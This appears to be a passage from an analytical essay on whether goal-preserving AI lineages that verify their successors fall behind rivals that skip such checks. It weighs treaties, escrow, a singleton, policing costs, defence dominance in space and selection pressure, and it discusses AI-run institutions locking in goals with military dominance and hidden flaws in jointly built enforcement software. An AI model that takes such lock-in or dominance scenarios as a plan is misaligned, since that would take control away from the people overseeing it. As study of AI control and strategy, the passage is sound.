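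Over a lineage of models, this part of the tax would shrink only if the number of dimensions grew faster than the number of abilities. If A's loss of growth were proportional to this part, and each generation had ten times as many dimensions but the same number of abilities, the losses would fall tenfold each generation and have a finite sum. If abilities grew as fast as dimensions, the losses would never shrink. The inherent component of the tax would remain in either case.

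This is a theory about an idealised model, and Young doesn't claim that its fit with earlier experiments confirms it. It assumes that safety and ability correspond to fixed directions, and its main case is a single direction, such as the one that governs whether a model refuses a request. A desire for forests might be spread over many directions. The theory does suggest that researchers could find out where a loss comes from by plotting the loss on each kind of task against model size. If a loss keeps falling as models grow, it comes from crowding, and if it levels off, it is probably inherent.

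### Which costs return

Work on tools and general methods is the most likely to need doing only once. The seL4 developers could have used their libraries for a second kernel, a model trained on old proofs wrote new ones, and a prover kept working when Philipp changed the AI that supplied the code. None of these examples depended much on the details of the next design.

The recurring work is specific to each system. seL4 needed another port for each new architecture, and each AI model needed its own internal measurements. A basic redesign can also invalidate assumptions that had seemed settled. A would therefore most plausibly require a large initial effort, a small effort for each minor revision and substantial new effort whenever its architecture changes.

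The records offer little guidance on delay because they count hours of work and leave out how fast rivals grow in the meantime. Suppose AI cuts each check from 240 working hours to six, as in Philipp's most favourable comparison, but also makes new designs arrive a hundred times as often. Each check then takes a fortieth of the time, but there are a hundred times as many, so A spends two and a half times as many hours on checking as before over the same period. Its waiting time rises in the same proportion unless it can check one design while it prepares the next.

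## Ending the competition by agreement or by a single authority

Even if checking successors never gets easier, A falls behind only while a rival skips the checks. If A and B both lose 10% of their growth to the checks in every generation, they stay level however long they compete. If no rival remains, the checks still slow A down but don't put it behind anyone.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines what could end this kind of competition. He defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everybody slightly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, but their land supported more people,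 so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, though nobody had chosen it for humanity.

Assadi gives three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but that almost nobody wants to see spread. Separate powers could agree on similar bans and keep to them, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. None of these guarantees that humanity will choose its future, but Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could do so without at least one of them. If it can't, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

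*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of the three factors is 50%, the lower bound is 12.5%. With three equal factors, the bound is below 1% only if each is under about 22%, and above 30%, the figure that the proponent of the three-step argument had in mind, only if each is over about 67%. These figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to its AI systems first, so the unconditional probability is lower. Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. He wants to show that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

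Under the strategy-stealing assumption, an agent that could check its successors without using any resources would keep its goals through any amount of competition. The bound is still plausible in that case, because an agent that is never safe from its rivals can never stop competing and plant the forest. The bound does not apply to the probability that A's goals disappear, which also depends on how many resources checking takes.

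### What the rivals could agree on

The simplest rule would be to make every lineage wait, say six months, between finishing a design and handing over control. A could use that time for its checks while B waits, so A would no longer fall behind by waiting. A would still have to spend resources on the inspection, and it would still fall behind when it rejects a powerful design that it can't understand. To remove that last disadvantage, the parties would have to ban such designs for everyone, and they would first have to agree on how well someone must understand a mind before it can legally be put in charge.

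They could instead require every successor to share its predecessor's goals. But then the inspectors would have to do all of A's work for every lineage, and for B they would have no particular goals to compare the successor's goals with.

Two goal-preserving lineages have a good reason to sign an agreement, even if their goals are opposed. Suppose lineage A, which wants forests, competes with a paperclip maximiser of equal size. For either of them, a thorough check reduces growth in that generation by 20% and removes all risk of losing its goals. Rushing doesn't slow growth but carries a 5% chance of losing the lineage's goals for good. The table shows the expected share of their combined resources that will end up under the control of agents that want forests.

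| | Rival checks thoroughly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A checks thoroughly | 50% | 44% |
| A rushes | 53% | 47.5% |

A and its rival each do better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both rush than if both check. The numbers are invented, and a higher risk from rushing would remove the incentive to rush. An enforceable agreement to check would help each of them by its own standards, even if neither cared about the other's goals.

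B has no such reason. It doesn't mind if its successor's goals change, so it gets half the resources whether both agents check or both rush, and 56% if it rushes while A checks.

### Checking compliance

People sometimes enforce agreements without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots and moved along one spot each day. They did all the monitoring themselves. Assadi takes this example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities often solve such problems without state control or private ownership. Cheating in Alanya is easy to see because the cheater has to fish in somebody else's spot, but a lineage could switch on an unchecked successor inside a building that no rival can enter.

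Rational parties can fail to agree because each has private information about its own strength, or because neither can bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose two states agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed resources 60–40 without fighting. The second state then has to worry that the first, now stronger, will demand more. This problem is especially severe for agents that redesign themselves, since the agent that signs an agreement may no longer exist when the agreement has to be kept.

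Assadi discusses escrow as one remedy, in which each party hands over a large sum beforehand and loses it if it breaks the agreement. In the example above, A gains about 2.8 percentage points of the total by cheating. If inspectors catch every violation, a deposit worth slightly more than that deters A. If they catch one in ten, the deposit has to be worth about 28 points, more than half of what A owns. The deposit also has to grow as the lineages do.

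Another remedy is a robot that the parties build together to enforce the agreement. Each side would then have to make sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in it, and the 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how difficult that could be. Entrants in the contest write code that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario, in which software compared an object with a reference measurement and reported only whether it was a nuclear warhead. The winning program altered how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A state could have used this to get credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi reports a colleague's observation that the trick might have failed in a language that allows formal proofs, but that even with proofs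 people can misunderstand what a jointly written program does.

If experts can miss a flaw in ordinary code, they could easily miss one in a large neural network. Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, as some writers expect, because systems that resemble today's neural networks may find their own workings about as opaque as people find their brains. He thinks technology could help, for example through cryptographic methods that let a party prove one fact without revealing anything else. But an agreement about successors' goals needs methods for reading goals, and A was at a disadvantage in the first place because there was no way to do this without using many resources.

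### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

The philosopher who listed ways that strategy-stealing could fail distinguishes two kinds of destructive competition. In the first, an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so all could gain from an agreement. The second involves agents with locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume and so gain nothing from restraint. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would willingly join a pact against doing this, but the locusts would not, because the burning is part of what they want. Somebody would have to restrain them by force or prevent them from coming into existence.

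Like the locusts, B gains nothing from an agreement to check goals and loses the advantage it had. It might still sign to avoid a war that would leave its successors with less. B's indifference also gives A something to bargain with, since B has no objection to a powerful successor that wants forests.

A could therefore propose that both lineages hand everything they own to one jointly designed agent. B would get a successor with twice the resources it could have supplied alone, and A would get a successor with its goals after one thorough check. B would have reason to refuse only if the delay let a third party get ahead, or if planting forests would leave its successors fewer or weaker. A locust would always object to the forests. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that parties whose values conflict could design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give those systems enough military power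 to enforce it.

A standing treaty with B would be much less reliable than a merger. A can try to build successors that keep its promises, but B has no reason to do the same unless its successors would lose power by breaking a promise. B's successor may also want something specific, such as lakes, in which case it will care a great deal about what its own successor wants. So A may have only one generation in which small concessions are enough to secure cooperation.

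### A singleton

Force could end the competition where an agreement fails. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control of the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

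A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that almost nobody notices. It could also be a moral code under which followers must favour one another, if enough agents adopted it that the rest found it worthwhile to join. The inhabitants of a singleton can have very different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

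One reason he gives for wanting a singleton is that it could steer evolution away from terrible outcomes by deliberately changing which traits help agents to multiply. He developed that concern in a separate paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In A's case, a singleton could penalize every handover that skips a check. If checking reduces A's growth by 10% and the singleton reduces B's growth by 10% for not checking, the two lineages stay level, and neither has to change its goals.

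A might also become the singleton itself. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a dominant institution doesn't need AI systems that can compete with unaligned ones, because it can ban the use of unaligned ones. It can take years to study one system's thinking.

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This requires AI that can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person, a way to give that AI the intended goals, and military and economic dominance that nobody can contest. The report argues that such an institution is possible but doesn't claim that anyone will build one. It expresses more confidence that the institution could store its goals and defeat its opponents than that its AI systems would keep the same goals, since nobody has an argument that rules out every source of drift. It expresses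 the most confidence about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without any economic or technological progress.

Even a world government that lasted millions of years might not last long enough. Assadi notes that one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

### How a singleton could lose its goals

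Competition can continue inside a singleton. Departments, regions and copies of the same mind all need resources, and a department that skips checks on its own staff may get more done and receive a larger budget. Agents who come to value budgets for their own sake may do better still. The philosopher who described the locusts doubts that anyone could, or would want to, stop selection at every level where it might occur. *AGI and Lock-in* replies, in effect, that selection needs variation, and that an institution can remove most of it with the same error correction, resets and supervision that limit drift. This is a good answer for an institution that decides who gets copied, but a weaker one for an institution that rewards results to stay efficient, because its parts then compete with each other as A and B did.

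A flaw that every mind in the institution shares is harder to deal with. One critic of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation that aims to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. But the argument exploits a weakness in how all the civilisation's minds reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Nobody has rewritten the goal, and every loyal official approves the change. Voting and consulting stored originals don't help, because the voters and the originals share the weakness.

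The institution could forbid any reasoning that looks like philosophy and let only a few systems work on technology. The critic doubted that any filter could recognise every dangerous argument, and added that new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. If the civilisation instead permanently fixed one design for producing pleasure, it might be stuck with a bad one. The critic also thought feasibility was the wrong question, since a method of staying stable could be technically feasible and still give up 99% of the universe's potential value. A defender answered that careful civilisations could repeat their reasoning under many different conditions and would probably get most things right eventually. But repetition wouldn't expose a weakness that every attempt shared.

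Distance also makes a single authority harder to maintain. By Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that settlements could stay loyal without supervision if each one left with stable goals and a fixed procedure for settling differences when it met the others. But suppose a thousand settlements are each a thousand light years from home and build a new generation of minds every year. A signal takes a thousand years to arrive, so each settlement goes through a thousand successions before anyone at home could learn of a problem in the first. If each succession has a 0.01% chance of losing the goals, about 95 of the settlements will have lost them by then. Those settlements would be most dangerous if they had empty space to expand into, and much less so if loyal settlements already held everything within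 reach.

### The cost of policing

To stop B from racing, someone has to watch B and anyone else who might start to behave like B. Ending the competition can therefore replace the work of checking one's own successors with the permanent work of policing everyone else's. A singleton that wants to keep its own goals has to do both.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme case in which one loyal AI system watches each person all the time. It estimates that renting hardware at least roughly as powerful as a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, the surveillance would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, around seven times world economic output in 2022. According to the paper, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one decade, the annual cost would be about $2.3 trillion at the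 faster rate, but at the slower rate it would still exceed world output in 2022.

A dominant institution probably wouldn't need to watch people very closely. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing comparable power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control. But most of the minds in such a world might be AI systems, and if only the watchers were reliable and every other mind needed its own watcher, half the population would be watchers. A watcher may also fail to understand a mind more capable than itself, so the institution might have to ban AI more capable than its own.

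Much of the effort and resources might be needed at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that once a society has set up central enforcement and continuous vetting of its important AI systems, it might need few extra resources to become several orders of magnitude more stable, though other factors could increase the amount. An institution could also secure itself for a few decades at first, then extend that period as its methods improved.

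Without outside competitors, the loss from constant policing doesn't compound. If policing takes 5% of output forever, 95% remains for forests or the institution's other goals. Whether A should prefer this to competing depends on how long the competition would otherwise last. Suppose A and B start with equal shares, and A can either lose 1% of its growth in every generation or accept a settlement that fixes both shares at half and takes 5% of each for policing. The settlement leaves A with 47.5% of the total. If A competes, it has more than that for about the first ten generations and less afterwards.

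Policing becomes a serious handicap again if the institution meets a rival it can't control, such as an alien civilisation or a breakaway settlement that has been growing without police. The same happens if the number of minds to watch grows faster than the resources for watching them. Even policing that takes few resources isn't enough if the chance of a successful revolt never falls from one century to the next.

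Successful policing may be the greater danger. To keep locust-like agents from gaining power, an authority would have to control who may create new minds, settle new places or build up strength. The philosopher who raised the problem compared this with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such control, at least over agents that value growth for its own sake, but warns that it could bring totalitarian rule, stagnation and an end to experiment. Bostrom notes that a badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours or copy their reforms, which could not happen with a bad singleton because it has no neighbours. Partly for this reason, Assadi suspects that it is more promising to promote agreements between separate powers than a world government.

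Goal preservation makes the danger worse, because the methods that would keep an all-powerful authority committed to forests would also keep it committed to lakes. If A competes for 100 generations and gives up 1% of its resources in each, it ends up with about 27% of what the two lineages own. If A values land in proportion to its area, it should support creating such an authority only if the chance that the authority will want forests is above 27%.

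## Ending the competition through finite resources and strong defences

A faster-growing rival, B, can hurt A by reaching unclaimed resources first or by taking what A already holds. Both dangers end, without a treaty or a world government, once no reachable resources are left to claim and holders can defend what they have with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to take it (*defence dominance*). A then won't lose territory to B, even if A spends a thousand years checking one successor while B's lineage goes through a thousand unchecked ones.

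A needs both conditions. Suppose an attacker must spend *κ* times as much as the defender spends on defence. If A devotes a fraction *f* of its resources *R*<sub>A</sub> to defence and B attacks with everything it owns, *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A is safe as long as

*κ f R*<sub>A</sub> > *R*<sub>B</sub>.

If A is a tenth of B's size, it has to spend more than 10% of its resources on defence when *κ* is 100, and a little over 1% when *κ* is 1,000. But no fixed *κ* protects A forever if B can keep outgrowing it. Suppose the two start at the same size and A loses 1% relative to B in each generation. Even if A spent everything on defence, its defence would fail after 110 generations with a *κ* of 3 and after 688 with a *κ* of 1,000. A's size relative to B's stops falling when there is nothing left to claim. But if attack were easy, the rivals would then fight over what they had already claimed,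 and A's checks could still put it behind.

Growth by settlement has to slow down eventually. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that settlers can't keep multiplying exponentially, because each one takes up some space. The expansion of the universe also limits how far they can spread. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so the only galaxies a probe leaving today could ever reach are those within some billions of light years.

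### The case that holders are safe

The philosopher who described the locusts said in his talk that he was surprised people kept telling him war in space would favour the defender. One commenter on the talk put the probability of that at about 80%. He argued that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets to some resources first can spend a small fraction of them on defence and be reasonably safe, unless an attacker spends far more.

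Distance also makes an attacker's information outdated. Suppose B wants to attack a star system ten light years away. B sees the system as it was ten years ago, and its fleet needs at least another ten years to arrive. If the defender doubles its resources every two years, it will have at least 1,024 times the resources B saw when it ordered the attack.

The commenter concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This figure assumes that locusts take everything if attack is easy and nothing if defence is easy. Neither assumption is obvious. If they took only half when attack was easy, the expected loss would be 10%. If they took everything when attack was easy, and also claimed enough extra places at the start to gain a tenth of the value when defence was easy, the expected loss would be 28%. His 80% probability that defence is easy is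 an intuition supported by a short argument, and other commenters complained that he hadn't defended it in detail. He agreed that the world would need serious safeguards if defence turned out to be weak, or while nobody knew whether it was.

A holder may be safe even if it can't stop every attack. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which considers war between civilisations around different stars, assumes that no defence always works and no attack is certain to achieve all its aims. Habitats in the outer parts of a system might survive the first strike, and colony ships might have left before it arrived, so the survivors could retaliate. The threat of retaliation would give B a reason to leave A alone, though it works less well on an attacker that doesn't mind losing what it has.

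### Soft targets and chain reactions

The commenter himself gave the main counterargument, which is that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy to hit because they can't change course fast enough. An attacker one light hour away would aim a beam of light at where the target was an hour ago, and the beam would take another hour to arrive. In those two hours, a small craft that accelerates unpredictably at just one millimetre per second squared can move about 26 kilometres, which is enough to escape a narrow beam but not enough to move a solar collector thousands of kilometres wide out of the way.

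A holder could build smaller, tougher structures instead. If these were half as productive, the holder would give up half its potential output for safety, even if it devoted hardly any resources to weapons. A and B would both lose this output, so A wouldn't fall further behind, but less would be left for forests.

Chain reactions would be worse. An attacker might be able to make a star explode or collapse large bodies into black holes. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state, a bubble of the lower state could form and spread at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Based on what better-informed people had told him, the same commenter guessed there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause this.

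Someone objected that one can't believe in both vacuum decay and strong defences. The commenter replied that he had left vacuum decay out of his definition because it gets nobody any resources. That is consistent, but it makes defence dominance less reassuring. A might be able to hold its territory against any thief and still lose it to someone who owned almost nothing and wanted to destroy everything. As far as anyone knows, nobody can stop a vacuum decay bubble once it has started, so the only protection would be to prevent anyone from starting one, which would require the policing discussed in the previous section.

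B has no reason to cause vacuum decay, because that would end its line of successors. But B doesn't check what those successors want, and over many generations one of them might want vacuum decay or use the threat of it to extract concessions. Such a threat works best against agents that have something to lose.

### How the balance changes with spending

The number *κ* may depend on how much both sides spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides spend more in simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, the increase at first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

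Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100*p*(1 − *p*) on average. As both sides search more, *p* rises, and the attacker's usable flaws increase from 9 when *p* is 10% to 25 at 50%. They then fall to 9 at 90% and about one at 99%, because the defender has repaired almost all the flaws.

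Similarly, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 by attacking through Belgium. Cost was apparently a significant reason France hadn't extended the line, so the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

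If space works like this, a settlement is most vulnerable just after it arrives, when it has few resources and can watch only a few directions. An attacker arriving a month later might still capture it, but one arriving a century later would probably fail. The race for a star system would therefore end some time after the first settlers landed, when they had covered the gaps in their defences.

It isn't clear that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies in space. They argue that its conditions probably hold for defence against drone swarms but not for missile defence, and a fast interstellar projectile is more like a missile than a drone. At 90% of the speed of light, a one-kilogram projectile has kinetic energy equivalent to about 28 megatons of TNT. A forest is much easier to wreck than a bunker, although the attacker has to supply the projectile's energy and doesn't gain control of a place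 by wrecking it.

The defender also has to invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies and cyberattacks. An attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, whatever the balance would be at higher levels of spending. A goal-preserving lineage that devoted all its resources to checking its successors and none to guarding its borders would therefore gain little from defence dominance.

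Partly effective defences may be the worst case. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, though wars then tend to be short and use few resources. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes large armies and the wars that still happen are large. The cost of checking would also matter to A for longest in this middle case, because any growth it gave up would mean a smaller army.

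People disagree about how violent a settled universe would be. An article in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the article's author, calls the article's picture of universal mutual fear largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

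### What a delay costs at top speed

When resources doubled at a steady rate, a one-month delay cost A the same share of B's resources whenever it happened. This changes once lineages grow mainly by spreading through space at some maximum speed *v*. Suppose A and B spread in separate directions and never meet, but B sets out at time zero and A sets out *D* years later. The volume each has reached grows with the cube of its travelling time, so at time *t* A has

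(*t* − *D*)³/*t*³ = (1 − *D*/*t*)³ ≈ 1 − 3*D*/*t*

times as much as B. A delay of one year leaves A about 3% behind after a century and about 0.0003% behind after a million years. Delay becomes cheap because growth becomes slow. A volume that grows like this doubles each time its age increases by 26%, which takes 26 years when the expansion is a century old and 260,000 years when it is a million years old.

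A small part of this loss is permanent because there is a limit to how far an agent can travel. If the furthest reachable places are ten billion light years away, an agent that leaves a year late at nearly the speed of light can no longer reach the outermost light year, which contains about three ten-billionths of the reachable volume. An agent that had the universe to itself could therefore think for a very long time before setting out.

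Even a delay at every stop is tolerable if the lineages go in separate directions. Suppose each step to the next star takes ten years, including building new probes, and A adds five weeks for checks. A then spreads about 1% more slowly than B and always has about 3% less volume, so the effect of the recurring delay no longer compounds.

### Racing for the same places

The result is very different if both lineages want the same stars and whoever arrives first can keep them. Let A and B start *L* light years apart and spread in all directions at the same speed, with A leaving *D* years after B. Far from both homes, A arrives first only in directions that are closer to its own side by more than B's head start. A's share of everything reachable is then about

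½(1 − *vD*/*L*),

where *v* is a fraction of the speed of light. The table compares the two situations for homes ten light years apart, probes at nearly the speed of light and a reach of ten billion light years.

| A's delay | Volume A loses if the directions are separate | A's share if both want the same places |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 1 year | 0.3 billionths | 45% |
| 5 years | 1.5 billionths | 25% |
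| 10 years | 3 billionths | Almost nothing beyond its home |

A's share falls to zero if its delay lasts as long as B's probes take to reach A's home. If both lineages start in the same solar system, which light crosses in a few hours, even a one-day delay could be too long.

That extreme case assumes that B can send probes everywhere at once. Suppose instead that each side needs ten years to build its fleet and launches towards the same targets at a steady rate, in its own random order. If A starts a year late, it still launches first towards about 40% of them. The share of targets that A reaches for first then depends on how long the delay is compared with the time it takes to build the fleet.

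A might also make up some of the lost time by using more energy. A probe at 99.995% of the speed of light takes 50 years longer than light to cover a million light years. A probe with twice the kinetic energy takes about 13 years longer than light, so it would arrive about 36 years ahead of the slower probe even if it left a year later. Over a thousand light years, the same extra energy saves less than two weeks. Unless B also used more energy or dust made such speeds too dangerous, a late lineage could therefore compete for distant places, though not for near ones.

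Small differences in average speed matter much more here than when the lineages expand in separate directions. Suppose A, the lineage that stops for five extra weeks at every star, starts at the same time as B and ten light years away. B's settlers gradually surround A, which ends up with a region roughly 1,000 light years across, about a hundredth of the width of our galaxy. B gets everything else it can reach.

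### Whether the fastest settlers take everything

One reply to this worry compares two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the stars with people living happy lives and one that wants only to spread. The happy civilisation can spread almost as fast as possible until it reaches the most distant places, and only then start using them to support happy lives. This argument applies strategy-stealing to space, and it includes a numerical estimate of the happy civilisation's disadvantage.

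A probe that can build a copy of itself at another star needs star maps, technical knowledge and capable AI, which may take up an enormous amount of storage. Instructions about what to do once the race is over might increase that storage by one part in a billion. Since storage would be only a small part of the probe, the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. It would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without the instructions over a journey of ten billion light years.

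With no outer limit, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal, because the faster settlers would enclose the slower ones just as they enclosed A. But it would need trillions of light years to have much effect, and only billions are within reach. With a limit of ten billion light years and homes ten light years apart, the slower side would still get practically half of everything. A handicap of one part in two billion would leave it with about 31%, so the limit makes a handicap harmless only if the handicap is extremely small.

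This estimate covers the storage needed to carry a goal but leaves out the work most important to A, verifying that the probe has the goal. Digital error correction can keep later copies faithful to the first, but A must still check the first copy before launch, when time is most valuable.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a future in which competition at the frontier never eases. Settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and send out "seeds" to other oases. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, because claims to empty places are hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. If settlers' values vary or can change, colonies can act on their own values, and the process lasts long enough, the settlers at the leading edge will eventually be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

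Deaths between oases then offset growth at each oasis, so on average only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. The settlers at the edge value mainly whatever keeps them there. Those who fall behind, if they keep their ancestors' preferences, use their resources to chase the frontier rather than build anything lasting. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

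A slower wave does badly in such a race. Hanson noted that a second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach only about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49, and earlier arrivals would already have taken the best resources from much of that half.

The two accounts differ mainly in how long selection has to work. Hanson assumed that the wave had travelled far enough for the fastest strategies to take over, while the opposing argument holds that the reachable universe is too small for tiny differences to matter. They also make different assumptions about drift. Hanson's settlers have changing values and, in the basic model, unchanging technology. Unchanging technology helps A, which makes most of its checks once per design and could copy a mature design for ever. Error correction might prevent most of the change in values, which would otherwise hurt A.

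Goals are also more likely to survive if settlers make fewer jumps between galaxies. If settlers reach the edge of the accessible universe in 10,000 jumps, and each jump has a 0.01% chance of corrupting their goals, only 37% of the lineages that reach the edge will still have their original goals. Under one proposal, a single solar system would instead send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe would then fill its own galaxy. With only one jump between galaxies, almost all lineages would arrive with their goals intact, and frontier competition would have very little time to favour one kind of goal over another.

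The race may use up resources even if neither side gains from it. One commenter who shared Hanson's concern gave an example in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends on the race. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each, but without the race they could each have had a whole galaxy.

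Others doubted that burning more resources would help, because a tiny fraction of them might be enough to send a huge number of probes at close to the speed of light. Nobody in that exchange had worked out the physics. Either way, the incentive to burn resources fades as the reachable universe fills up, since there is no reason to burn the last places settled in order to reach others. The happy civilisation could stop well before then.

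### Careful before the launch or after it

Strong defences therefore make A's early checks do it much more harm and its later ones almost none. Suppose A has a 1% recurring cost for 20 generations before anyone leaves the solar system, and each lineage then claims space in proportion to its resources. A starts settling space with 82% of B's resources and gets 45% of the territory. If A can defend that territory with few resources, the same recurring cost over the next million generations will slow its projects but won't reduce its territory.

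A would naturally postpone whatever it can. Its first probes could claim places, defend them and wait for later orders while A worked out at home what its forests should be like. Such probes would need far less judgement than a successor in charge of everything, but they would still have to build and fight without help and recognise genuine orders. If they had the wrong goals, their defences would prevent A from taking the places back, just as they would prevent B from taking them.

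How long A should check its first probes depends on how far away B is. Suppose all the probes share one design, which has a 5% chance of having the wrong goals. Another year of tests would cut that to 1%. If B is ten light years away and probes travel at nearly the speed of light, launching now gives A an expected 47.5% of everything (95% of one half), while waiting gives it 44.6% (99% of 45%). If B is a hundred light years away, a year's delay loses A so little territory that waiting raises its expected share to 49.0%. The closer the rival is, the less thoroughly A can check its probes without losing more than it gains, and the first serious rivals will probably be very close.

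An agreed launch date would spare A this choice, but the chance to agree on one might not last, because nobody can recall a probe that outruns every message sent after it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also expected the character of future settlers to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people can have a lasting influence on the future in ways other than preventing catastrophes. He lists decisions about space governance among those that will structure the world after AI can match people at most kinds of work. He thinks committing now to one vision of an ideal future would be a great mistake, and would prefer to keep many possible futures open and have people make major decisions carefully. A race to claim defensible places works against this because it rewards whoever settles on a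 goal first or doesn't care which goal its probes have.

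## Whether selection works against stable goals

None of the ways of ending the competition is certain to work, so suppose A and B compete for a long time. The argument that selection eliminates agents like A needs further assumptions at each step, first to show that goal preservation uses resources, then that these agents lose ground as a result, and finally that they die out.

### From a cost to extinction

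A's checks put it at a disadvantage only if a rival skips them, and the checks don't create such a rival. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* makes a similar point about AI systems aligned with humans. If humans stop penalising misaligned systems at deployment and alignment brings no advantage in shocks, every aligned type declines on average relative to a fully self-directed one, and declines faster the more AI generations fit into one human generation. But selection only changes the proportions of the types that are present, so if the fastest-growing type is missing, it can't spread until something introduces it.

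The rival, B, must also be able to grow without A's help. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents whose constitutions, or basic principles, guide how they trade and expand. It suggests that principles against trading with selfish partners might counter a drift towards selfishness. A could likewise refuse to trade with B. Suppose B gains a 10% advantage over A each generation by skipping checks. If a boycott cut B's growth by 12% and A's by only 1%, A would come out slightly ahead.

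If A loses share, the cause may be bad luck rather than selection. Tomasik discusses Christiano's argument that owners of capital could keep a constant share of a growing world if machines took on their owners' values. He objects that people back different investments, some of which do much better than others. Christiano agreed that only the expected share would stay constant. An observer would therefore have to compare many lineages to show that checking caused the loss.

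Agents like A will disappear altogether only if their costs add up without limit, the competition never ends, and they have no territory that they can hold however small they become. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) studies lineages that deploy copies of AI agents and receive more capacity the better they perform. He derives that types that do worse than the alternatives are eliminated, but he assumes, among other things, that resources are rival (what one lineage uses, another can't) and that innovation is rare. The second assumption fits A's situation poorly, because new designs account for much of the cost of A's checks. Where innovation is rare, A may have little left to check.

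### Two opposing pressures

Agents that skip checks grow faster, which pushes lineages towards carelessness. But agents whose successors resemble them will have more descendants like themselves, which pushes lineages towards fidelity. The essay that makes the three-step argument concludes that selection favours some intermediate level of stability, not complete indifference. This level varies with the circumstances and needn't be the highest possible.

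An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a lineage spends a fraction *c* of its growth on checks, and that in each generation a fraction

0.2·*e*<sup>−50*c*</sup>

of its resources passes to successors with different goals. Without checks, it loses a fifth of its resources to drift each generation. The first checks do a lot of good and later ones do less. The combined loss is roughly *c* + 0.2·*e*<sup>−50*c*</sup>, which is smallest when a little more spending would save exactly as much drift as it costs. That happens when 10·*e*<sup>−50*c*</sup> = 1, so *c* is about 4.6%. Drift still takes 2% of the lineage's resources each generation, for a combined loss of 6.6%. Spending 10% would nearly eliminate drift but raise the combined loss to 10.1%.

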